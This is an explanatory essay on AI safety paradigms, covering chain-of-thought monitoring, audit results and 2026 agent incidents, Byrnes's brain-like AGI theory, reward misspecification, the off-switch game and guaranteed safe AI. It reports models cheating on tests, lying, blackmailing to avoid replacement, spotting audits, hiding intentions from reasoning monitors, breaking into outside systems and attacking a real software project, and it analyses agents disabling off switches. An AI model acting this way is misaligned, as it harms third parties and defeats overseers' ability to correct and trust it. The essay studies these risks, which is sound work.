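Language models may also be safer because of how the network is designed. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. When an argument needs more steps in sequence than the layers can handle, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the chain of thought therefore serves as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, so a monitor that reads it can sometimes catch an intention to misbehave. They called this opportunity fragile and advised developers to measure how well monitoring works and consider the results when deciding how to train and release models.

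Reinforcement learning can make a model rely more on this text. A commenter on Brandes's 2024 post imagined two models learning to find remainders, such as what is left when 6 + 2 is divided by 5. The large model learns to give the answer immediately. The small one can't do this, but reinforcement learning teaches it to write out the steps, and it becomes just as accurate. Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written steps by inserting a wrong one and seeing whether the answer gets worse.

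At a given level of capability, the commenter prefers a weaker network that reasons at length to a stronger one that answers immediately. Brandes objected to holding capability fixed, because reinforcement learning also makes models more capable, and the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level. The commenter's comparison is more useful to a developer who will reach that level anyway, and Brandes's objection to someone who could still prevent that.

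The reasoning may become less readable if only the final answer earns a reward, because nothing then keeps the text in ordinary language. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that an early version of its open model mixed languages as it reasoned. Rewarding the model for sticking to one language fixed this but made it slightly less accurate. The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 was mostly English but used some words, such as "overshadow", in strange ways.

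If training grades a model's reasoning, a model that loses points for writing down a bad intention may learn to leave it out and act on it anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, has a section about the company exposing its models' chain of thought to such grading "quite a lot."

A change of architecture could remove the need to reason in text. In Coconut, an experimental system from researchers at Meta (2024), the network feeds its last internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. It can then reason for many steps without writing anything.

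By late 2026, leading and open models had moved only partway toward latent reasoning, which is reasoning without words. They still wrote out their reasoning, mostly in ordinary language, and the best-documented systems that used latent reasoning were small research models. Byrnes takes the readable text as a sign that reinforcement learning hasn't transformed these models. He contrasts them with a teenager who spends years becoming a research mathematician and then writes notes her younger self couldn't follow. But as a commenter replied, text can stay readable while leaving out steps or misrepresenting the computation that produced it. Developers could also give up readable reasoning if an alternative worked better, which is why some people want rules to protect it.

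### Audits and incidents

By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic, and reinforcement learning had become a much larger part of training. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that the first models trained with a lot of it made him nervous. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, o3 lied frequently, and most such models were willing to blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid being replaced. Anthropic measures such behavior with automated audits. One model sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript.

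Misbehavior in these audits fell a lot between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, even as developers scaled up reinforcement learning. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Blackmail and similar misconduct fell to almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, after Anthropic added some fairly simple training data. This is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning must steadily reduce whatever niceness pretraining provides.

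The models might have learned to recognize audits and behave well during them. Anthropic investigated and found a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much better at spotting tests. After the company removed the dataset, the model spotted fewer tests and also misbehaved less, which is not what one would expect if it behaved well only when it noticed a test. Leike nevertheless describes current alignment work as "easy mode", because people can still understand what the models do.

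Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, estimates the risk from pretraining separately from the risk that reinforcement learning adds. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he recalls that in early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe at 5–10% from pretraining alone, 10–15% from reinforcement learning that brings out a bad character latent in the model, and 20–25% from reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world. He has since lowered the figure for pretraining to 1–5%, because much larger models have still behaved like predictors.

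Hubinger still worries most about long tasks. An AI that learned to run a business for years would get more reward if it gathered resources and influence and kept itself running. An agent with lasting goals would also have a reason to fake good behavior during training, to keep those goals from being changed. There had been little training of this kind when he wrote, so the improving audits couldn't show whether developers' methods would still work under it.

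In 2026 agents began to cause trouble outside simulations. That July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. Critics of reinforcement learning would expect this from models that had learned to pursue scores.

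In the same month, a Claude model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. It had the relevant human concept but acted against it, so absorbing human values before becoming dangerous is not enough to make a model safe. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

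*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic's August 2026 report, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains in detail, raised the rating to low.

METR examined that rating in October 2026 in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

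METR's explanation matters more than the rating for comparing paradigms, because limited capability will no longer provide protection once a language model is transformative. Good evidence that alignment training works would be more useful, because it might still apply to stronger models. Brain-like learners have no comparable record, so estimates of their risk still depend almost entirely on theoretical arguments like Byrnes's.

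## Whether to discourage AI research inspired by neuroscience

If Steven Byrnes's theory of where the brain gets its goals is right, some neuroscience brings a dangerous kind of AI closer, while other neuroscience would help make that AI safe. Funders could then support the second kind of neuroscience without the first.

### How the brain gets its goals

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain belongs to a learning subsystem that starts out blank. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genome sets in advance. Byrnes compares these rules to the "business logic" in a company's software, such as attaching a certain tax form for customers in Texas. When an animal is undernourished, one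 such rule makes it hungry, raises the reward for finding food and lowers fertility.

A fixed rule needs a trigger that learning doesn't change. For example, mice run from a dark shape expanding overhead because it is often a diving bird. The genome can't connect this reaction to neurons in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns what to represent, so different neurons might respond to birds in different mice. The brainstem therefore has its own crude visual system.

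Evolution couldn't supply a detector for debts or job interviews, yet people find these frightening. Byrnes's explanation is that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of circuits that he calls thought assessors. Each one learns to predict a single steering signal, such as the signal for crying or for releasing a stress hormone. A decision then works roughly like this:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'm going to eat that cake."
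2. Each thought assessor predicts from the active neurons what its own steering signal is about to do. One might predict a sweet taste.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with what it senses directly, such as hunger or pain, and computes how good the thought is.
4. The cortex keeps a thought that scores well, and may act on it. It drops one that scores badly and tries another.
5. The outcome corrects the predictions. If the cake turns out to be salty, the same thought will predict less sweetness next time.

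Byrnes's best-developed example is laughter. In *A Theory of Laughter*, he proposes that people laugh when the steering subsystem receives some evidence of danger and stronger evidence of safety at the same time. A friend's fingers on your neck set off a startle reaction, but you know you are among friends, so you laugh. If a stranger did it, you would scream. The rule makes sense if laughter evolved to signal play, which lets young animals practice fighting without starting a real fight. Rats make an ultrasonic chirp when they play or when researchers tickle them.

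Babies laugh at peekaboo, and adults laugh at awkward remarks even though nothing in the hypothalamus represents awkwardness. According to the theory, adults still use the same rule as babies. Over the years, their thought assessors have learned which thoughts come before the danger signal and which before the safety signal, so an idea can now trigger both.

The evidence for this is incomplete. People with a form of epilepsy that causes fits of laughter often have damage in the hypothalamus or in certain parts of the cortex, according to BrainFacts. Rats without a cortex play much as other rats do. But Byrnes hasn't been able to identify the cells that apply the rule. Destroying one cluster of cells in the hypothalamus cut rodents' laughter more than tenfold, but other experiments suggest that this cluster controls defensive behavior, so the damage may have spread to neighboring cells. Researchers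 have also located a laughter area in the brainstem, but it probably carries out the decision to laugh rather than making it.

The broader theory has some independent support. In an essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist at Convergent Research, cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if most of the brain's specific evolved instructions were in those regions and the cortex relied on learning. Other researchers have found cells in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company.

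Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject the idea that the cortex starts out blank, as Byrnes acknowledges in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. If the cortex has a lot of innate content, research on it might also reveal something about human motives, and it would be harder to divide neuroscience into a dangerous part and a helpful part.

### Why a copied learner could have inhuman motives

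Byrnes sorts the drives a developer could build into a brain-like system into three groups. Some are probably necessary for intelligence, such as curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to language. Others are found in humans but are unnecessary for intelligence, including the social instincts behind guilt, sympathy and loyalty. The third group is anything else a programmer invents, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

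He cites people who largely lack social instincts as evidence that these instincts are unnecessary. High-functioning sociopaths understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it and can carry out elaborate plans, but ethics doesn't motivate them. A developer in a hurry would therefore copy the learning subsystem, add curiosity and reward the system for the task at hand. An AI rewarded for increasing a bank balance would seem to work well until it became capable enough to hack the bank.

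Jeff Hawkins, a brain researcher whose two-part picture of the brain influenced Byrnes, argues, in Byrnes's paraphrase, that a copied cortex would have no goals and would be as harmless as a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. A useful system also needs something to steer it, and Hawkins says little about how to design that part.

Good motives also won't appear just because a system is intelligent. If researchers set the reward in MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, to zero in every situation, it would make random moves forever and never develop a concern for justice. This supports the claim that motives need a source, though it doesn't show that the source must be a copy of human instincts. Byrnes thinks some invented drives might be very safe, but nobody knows how to write one.

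### Which part of the brain to understand first

Byrnes wants researchers to work out the steering subsystem first and the cortex much later. Understanding the cortex first would let people build very capable systems before anyone knows how to make those systems care about others. He says nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms are doing the reverse, studying how a reward changes what the brain has learned, while he wants to know how the brain computes the reward.

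Suppose that at the current pace, researchers will take 10 more years to understand the cortex and 15 to understand social instincts. For five years, people could build the learner but not the compassion. If enough researchers switched from the cortex to social instincts to make those figures 13 and 11, developers would instead have a two-year head start on safety. Switching would both bring the safety knowledge forward and delay the dangerous knowledge.

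Unfortunately, the cortex is probably the easier part. It repeats roughly the same circuit about 100 million times, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of unrelated circuits. Researchers have studied few of these closely, except those that matter for a disease, such as the hunger circuits involved in obesity.

Connectomics, the effort to map every connection between neurons, could help with this. Byrnes supports it because he expects it to reveal much more about steering than about learning. Most connections in the cortex record what an animal has learned, so mapping them is like copying the weights of a trained neural network, which gives only indirect clues about the method that trained it. In the hypothalamus, by contrast, the wiring largely is the innate rule. A map would save researchers from measuring each circuit separately, but they would still have to interpret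 and test the circuits and find out which chemical signals the cells use.

Brain maps might also make whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular person's brain, a realistic alternative. Emulation is attractive because people know roughly what motives to expect from a human mind. The usual objection is that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build a brain-like AI sooner, and Byrnes agrees that brain-like AI would probably come first. But if a complete human map already existed when researchers worked out the learning algorithm, emulation might arrive at nearly the same time. With luck and strict secrecy, emulations could then exist for a few years before brain-like AI did.

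Getting from brain mapping to emulation depends on several uncertain steps. A wiring map leaves out gene expression, chemical signals that spread between cells, and the cells that support neurons. A developer could replace a poorly understood part of the brain with ordinary software and still have a working AI, but an emulation of a person might fail with the same substitution. Emulation is therefore a possible bonus of brain mapping, and the information about steering is the better reason to fund the mapping.

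### The case for learning from the brain

Many neuroscientists think that studying the brain could help make AI safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) points out that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without killing themselves and cooperate with others. Researchers who knew how the brain produces these abilities might be able to give them to AI. The paper evaluates eight ways of doing so.

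| Route | What researchers would do | Main safety aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory systems | Model how brains perceive and copy what makes perception reliable | Handling unfamiliar inputs |
| Embodied digital twins | Train models on brain activity and behavior, then give them virtual bodies | Simulating a human-like mind |
| Biophysical models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and activity | Simulating a human-like mind |
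| Cognitive architectures | Scale up mathematical models of human thought | Simulating a mind and checking its behavior |
| Brain data for fine-tuning | Adjust AI so that its internal representations resemble people's | Doing what people mean |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages modeled on evolution | Doing what people mean |
| The brain's loss functions | Infer what the brain's learning rewards and penalizes | Doing what people mean |
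| Interpretability | Study AI with methods from neuroscience | Checking that AI works as intended |

A funder who accepts Byrnes's argument could support only some of these routes. Interpretability applies to existing AI and needn't reveal how the cortex learns. Inferring the brain's loss functions is close to what Byrnes wants. Trying to reproduce a whole mind is riskier, because a partial success might produce the learner without its drives. Mineault and colleagues also consider this kind of tradeoff and prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability.

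The roadmap acknowledges that people wage war and favor their own groups, so it recommends copying selected features of the brain rather than the whole. But human cooperation is evidence about a learner combined with human drives, and it doesn't show that the learner would be safe without those drives. Human cooperation also developed among individuals of similar strength who couldn't copy themselves, so it is weaker evidence about how the same drives would work in a system far more powerful than anyone around it.

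In Asterisk, Marblestone, who co-wrote the roadmap, argues more specifically that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and rules for learning from errors but have barely explored which training signals to use. The brain has an elaborate set of these signals. When a young songbird practices alone, for example, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a song it has memorized from an older bird, but the same circuits suppress this error signal when it sings to a mate. Marblestone hopes that understanding how human brains reward kindness will help people design rewards for AI, though he warns that the results might not carry over to a superintelligence.

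This argument supports funding research on steering, but it raises a problem for Byrnes's division. Many of evolution's training signals exist to help animals learn faster, so knowing them might make AI more capable as well as safer. If AI has already mastered learning rules, as Marblestone thinks, then secrecy about the cortex would protect little, and the training signals might be what AI still lacks. Byrnes agrees that intelligence requires a few drives, such as curiosity, but expects engineers to supply these without much help from neuroscience. He thinks the learning algorithm is the hard part. Under either view, a funder can reduce the risk by choosing projects on compassion and guilt over projects on curiosity and play.

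### How much computing power a brain-like system would need

Whether an attempt to hold back this research could succeed depends on how many people could use a discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. He also estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. He expects a team would in practice use something like ten data-center chips for a couple of weeks.

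If so, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build such a system once they knew how, and monitoring giant data centers would hardly help. Byrnes also thinks that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research and two years of calendar time.

His main evidence is that the human brain exists and that a fairly small genome specifies it. One commenter replied that the first working versions would be much less efficient. They might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, in which case they would appear in large data centers more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

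Another commenter pointed out that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations, each useful on its own. If there are 20 of them, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre system and then spend years looking for the rest. Byrnes answered that a system with only some of the pieces would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, so few people would notice it. A third commenter compared this to copying a modern steam engine part by part, which might produce nothing that works until the last part is added.

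Others questioned the hardware estimate. Brains move a lot of information between distant neurons, and current chips are better at arithmetic than at moving data. One commenter cited an estimate that matching a brain's data movement would take 5,000 modern chips, but the estimate came from OpenAI's o3 model and the commenter hadn't checked it. Another comment put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, 15 times Byrnes's figure for training, and priced it at about $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, Byrnes's version would cost about $13,000, and a small company could afford either.

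The finished technology would quite plausibly be cheap, but it is much less certain that the first version would be. If the first version needs a data center, governments will have some time to see it coming and write rules. If it doesn't, almost all the useful preparation has to happen before the discovery.

### Four options for funders and researchers

#### Do nothing

Leaving neuroscience alone does not harm medicine or draw attention to dangerous ideas. It is a good choice if language models remain the leading paradigm because, as Marblestone says, Byrnes's model would then have little to offer AI safety. AI researchers have also relied less on neuroscience since about 2020, when many concluded that simple methods with huge amounts of computing power work better than designs based on the brain.

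But engineers could also reinvent the brain's methods. Startups now pursuing reinforcement learning from experience, such as Ineffable Intelligence, could build something close to a brain-like learner without any new discoveries about the cortex, and restraint among neuroscientists would not stop them. Research on compassion might still help make their systems safer, and a funder who does nothing gives up that possible benefit.

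#### Discourage the research openly

A funder could announce that it won't support work on the cortex's learning algorithm, or campaign for others to stop. A broad policy against brain research would hurt work on strokes, epilepsy and dementia. A narrow policy would harm medicine less, because building a brain-like AI takes much less knowledge than understanding the brain, and most research on the cortex isn't needed for it. But the funder would then have to specify which algorithms look dangerous, and ambitious developers could use that list to decide where to look.

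Discouraging this research probably wouldn't work with many independent groups either. Byrnes believes that progress toward this kind of AI comes from researchers who test small models and publish the results online. He calls regulating that activity "a hell of an ask" and recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway before courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional. Researchers who want to replace language models can also use public criticism of those models to their advantage, and some already describe their work with reassuring words such as "controllability" and "robustness." A funder therefore has to consider what a project would reveal, whatever its stated aim.

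#### Keep dangerous ideas private

Researchers can instead decide individually not to publish ideas that would mostly help people build the learner. Byrnes does this. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he declined to explain in detail why he expects current models to hit a limit. He said the explanation is worthless if he is wrong and could help someone build the next paradigm if he is right. He is more willing to discuss it privately with safety researchers.

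How much it helps for one group to stop looking for the algorithm depends on how many others are looking. Suppose ten groups work independently, and each would take 50 years on average to find it alone, with the same chance of success every year. The first discovery then comes after five years on average. If one group stops, the average rises to about 5.6 years, a delay of nearly seven months. With 100 groups that would each take 500 years, the first discovery also comes after five years on average, but one group's withdrawal delays it by only 18 days. Keeping an unfinished idea quiet matters more when publishing it would speed up all the other groups.

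Medicine loses little if researchers withhold only ideas about learning algorithms and still publish findings about disease. Secrecy harms the safety debate more, since outsiders can't check arguments they haven't heard. Their checks matter here because the case for secrecy partly depends on what language models can do. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects language models to remain everyday research tools, like programming software, and never become autonomous researchers, but he adds that he could be wrong about their limits. If he is, they might work out the brain's algorithm from neuroscience papers that are already public, and secrecy wouldn't delay its discovery for long.

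#### Fund research on the steering subsystem

Funders can use grants to draw researchers toward steering without asking anyone else to stop their work. Research on steering also benefits medicine directly. Marblestone suggests that addiction, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder may be failures of the brain's internal teaching signals, and researchers can apply for money to study the hypothalamus on those grounds without mentioning AI. That also keeps attention away from the cortex.

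One affordable project would start from the laughter area in the brainstem and trace its connections backward to the cells that determine when a person laughs. Byrnes thinks a laboratory could do this soon with standard methods. The project would test whether researchers can find and read an innate social rule before they spend much more on harder cases such as compassion. The finding wouldn't make AI safe, since a system could laugh like a person and still kill everyone. But if researchers can't do it for laughter, the case for the larger program becomes much weaker.

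Many groups can contribute to steering research without coordinating, but it helps only if the people who build brain-like AI use the results. Byrnes told the Future of Life Institute that competition could favor companies with callous, profit-seeking systems even if a safe design existed. If tens of thousands of groups could build such systems, some would probably ignore the safe design. Funding steering research makes a good outcome possible without making it likely, but it has the best ratio of benefit to risk of the four options. It is also compatible with private caution about learning algorithms, as long as grant-makers check whether each new finding about rewards would make AI kinder or mainly help it learn faster.

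## Planners that pursue a written-down objective

Byrnes worries about brain-like learners mainly because nobody knows how to write a reward that would give them good motives. An explicit-utility agent avoids part of this problem because people write the objective it acts on and can check it before the agent does anything, though they still have to write the right objective.

### How a small error in the objective grows

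An explicit-utility agent takes the plan with the highest expected score. Written out in full, the expected score of a plan *a* is

E[U | *a*] = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over every possible outcome *o*. The world model supplies the probabilities, and the written objective supplies the scores.

Suppose a hospital uses such an agent to schedule operations. The managers want to give 1 point for each patient treated and subtract 5 for each complication. Because the agent can count only the complications in the hospital's records, they write "recorded complications" instead. The world model predicts these daily averages:

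| Plan | Patients | Complications | Recorded | Agent's score | Managers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Hurried | 26 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Hurried, with early discharge | 26 | 3 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 11 |

If the agent considers only the first two plans, it picks the right one despite its flawed objective. When it also considers early discharge, it sends patients home before their complications can be recorded, so the more thorough search produces a worse result. If one plan in a thousand exploits a gap like this, an agent that checks ten random plans has about a 1% chance of finding one, while one that checks 10,000 almost certainly will.

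Because the objective is readable, the managers can correct the error by changing a single word, without retraining the world model. Mathematicians can also prove how an agent with a given objective will behave, which is much harder when the goals are spread across a language model's internal numbers.

But it isn't obvious what the managers should write instead. Adding records from family doctors would close this gap but leave others, such as pain, or risky patients whom surgeons turn away. Nobody can list everything people care about, and people disagree about how much each item should count.

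### The robot that flipped the brick

A simulated robot arm trained to stack Lego bricks flipped one instead. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, found that rewarding only a finished stack didn't work, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore added partial rewards, such as 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it, with 1 for stacking it.

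The partial rewards caused unexpected failures. The arm flipped the brick because the researchers had calculated a grasping reward from the wrong point on it. In another version the arm never stacked the brick, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the one for stacking. With better rewards and training, the arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

This arm learned by trial and error and had no world model to plan with, so it had to stumble on each loophole. The researchers could watch this happen and fix the reward. A planner could find a loophole by predicting the results of its actions, then exploit it on its first real attempt.

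The case also favors planners in another way. The mistakes were in the partial rewards, which the arm needed only as hints. When Popov and colleagues started its attempts at various points along a successful stacking motion, rewarding only the finished stack was enough. A planner that looks far enough ahead might not need hints either, so people could give it the simple, correct objective. But few objectives are as easy to define as stacking bricks.

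### LeCun's guardrails

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) divides the cost its agent minimizes into two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed and measures the agent's current "discomfort," while the critic learns to predict future discomfort. The agent carries out only the first action or first few actions of its best plan, then plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used it since the 1950s.

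LeCun's later talk, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), gives safety more prominence. It adds guardrail objectives, which are permanent cost terms meant to keep the agent safe while it pursues its task. These terms apply to every predicted step as well as the final result, and at every level of planning. If an agent were arranging a trip from New York to Paris, they would apply both when it chose an airport and when it hailed a taxi. LeCun describes such systems as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning."

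Developers use fine-tuning to make language models behave, and LeCun argues that it can't work. If each token has probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one, but language models now write long, correct arguments and fix mistakes along the way. LeCun noted in October 2026 that AI can prove theorems, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. His case for guardrails doesn't depend on the formula, because a guardrail can rule out a plan before the agent acts, while fine-tuning only makes bad behavior less likely.

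Byrnes replied to the 2022 design in 2023, and he thinks it could lead to a controllable AI, but only if somebody solves the open problem of what code to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests drives such as hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure at other people's joy. A robot whose cost rises as its battery runs down has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Removing hunger wouldn't help much, because almost any ambitious goal, even designing a better solar cell, gives an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

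The friendly drives are also hard to write. LeCun doesn't explain how to compute joy, so Byrnes guessed at a method. People would rate video frames for how happy the humans in them look and whether those humans are praising the robot. Developers would train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it inside the cost module. The agent could then get the highest ratings by strapping people to beds and drugging them until they thanked it deliriously.

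The frozen network would have to score scenes unlike any that people had rated, and the critic would have to score plans unlike any the agent had tried. Since the agent searches for whatever scores best, it would tend to find plans that the network or the critic overrates. Making the cost function permanent stops the agent from tampering with it, but also preserves the mistakes in it.

LeCun still expects people to stay in charge, even of AI systems that are better than people at research. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that "we will still be their boss." That would follow if the systems' objectives made them take instructions, but Byrnes considers writing such objectives an unsolved problem.

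Guardrails look much more promising where a sensor can measure the harm. For example, a planner can be told to keep a chemical reactor below a certain temperature without anyone having to define human happiness. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, plans to work on applications including industrial process control, and promises planning "subject to safety guardrails." But these guardrails check predicted temperatures, which may differ from the real ones. An accurate world model isn't enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, points out that errors in observation, memory, scoring or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

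### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is associated with a different approach, the assistance game, in which the machine tries to maximize what a person wants but starts out unsure what that is and treats the person's behavior as evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyzes a simple version in which a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to stop it.

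Suppose a hospital's agent is considering raising a patient's dose. It estimates a 60% chance that the change is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the doctor knows which case is true and blocks the harmful one, asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the agent has a reason to leave the doctor in control.

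Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human is rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A planner that treats its objective as certain gains nothing from asking and has an incentive to disable its off switch if the human might make a mistake.

Real doctors make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong call with probability *m*, asking is worth 6 − 10*m*, so the agent asks if *m* is below 0.4. Suppose the agent then becomes 95% sure that the higher dose is good. Acting immediately is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10*m*, so the agent bypasses any doctor who is wrong more than 5% of the time. The more confident an agent becomes, the less reason it has to defer, even if it has learned the wrong thing, which is when people most need the off switch.

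Designers can't solve this by keeping the agent very unsure about the objective, because it would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows when the agent has more options. They also point out that in their game, the robot learns about the objective only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it could from that source and then decide for itself.

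Later work has relaxed only some assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. That result assumes that both players know the same starting probabilities, and it covers only a single interaction, which is very different from working with people for years.

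An assistance game replaces a written objective with a written theory of how human behavior reveals what people want. Mistakes in the theory are less serious than mistakes in an objective because evidence can correct some of them, but others can remain. For example, if the hospital's agent assumes that patients who don't complain are comfortable, every quiet patient in pain will make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

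### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The design combines a world model that describes what could happen, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a weaker guarantee under that model, such as a limit on the probability of harm.

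Suppose an AI controls an infusion pump, and the specification is that a patient's body must never contain more than 40 mg of a drug. The world model assumes that every patient clears at least 5% of the drug per hour. If the pump gives 2 mg an hour, the amount in the body levels off at 2 / 0.05 = 40 mg or less, so the verifier can prove that the pump is safe. A patient with failing kidneys who clears only 2% per hour would end up with 100 mg. The proof is mathematically correct, but it doesn't apply to this patient because the world model assumes faster clearance.

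The proof protects real patients only if the world behaves as the model allows and the specification covers the harms people care about. The working pump, including its sensors, must also match the one the verifier checked, and the verifier must be sound.

Dalrymple and colleagues address the first condition by requiring the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. It can ignore effects that don't, so the pump's model needn't include the weather. Where feasible, the model should include too many possibilities rather than too few. But allowing for patients who clear only 1% of the drug per hour would limit the pump to 0.4 mg an hour, which may be too little to treat anyone.

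Doubt about the model also limits how much assurance the proof gives. Suppose the proof puts the chance of harm at no more than one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model has left out something important. The chance of harm could then be as high as about 1%. A tighter proof would barely change that figure, so further effort should go into the model.

Modeling how millions of people will react to an AI's advice, or defining manipulation precisely enough for a verifier, would be much harder than measuring how fast patients clear a drug, which doctors can do. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version of it. A verifier could work with the symbolic version, and the agent could detect when it departs from its specification. The paper cites earlier research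 in which learned models had measurable errors. Such measurements would help most in familiar situations, but a transformative AI would create many unfamiliar ones.

### Do language models have utility functions too?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) presents evidence that language models may also have utility functions, which comparisons usually assume only planners have. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Larger models were more consistent. If they preferred A to B and B to C, they were more likely to prefer A to C.

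The researchers also tested whether the models treat gambles as an expected-utility agent would. If a model's choices imply a score of 10 for one outcome and 0 for another, it should rank a 50/50 gamble between them about level with an outcome that scores 5. The researchers conclude that language models have "coherent, emergent value systems" that go beyond repeating biases in their training data.

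This conclusion is open to several objections. A model that must choose A or B will pick one even if it has no preference, so researchers should check whether the ranking stays the same when they reword the questions and allow "no preference" as an answer. The scores may also fit a model's choices without producing them. *Utility Engineering* partly addresses this second objection by looking for the scores inside the networks, but a network can contain information without using it.

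More seriously, answers to questions may not predict actions. For example, someone who judged the Claude model in the UK AI Security Institute's test by its answers would not have expected it to attack a real software project.

If the scores predict what language models do as agents, these models will share the main danger of explicit-utility agents without the advantage of an objective that people wrote and can read. Researchers could still estimate the objective by asking the models many questions, and perhaps change it through training. But the estimate could be wrong in the unusual situations that matter most, which would make a readable objective more valuable.

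## Predictors built to have no goals

An explicit-utility agent is only as safe as the objective people write for it. Yoshua Bengio designed Scientist AI to avoid that problem by keeping goals out of the most powerful part of the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would report their uncertainty. The paper traces the worst risks of advanced AI to agency. For example, an agent that could seize control of its own reward would score highest by doing so and then preventing anyone from switching it off.

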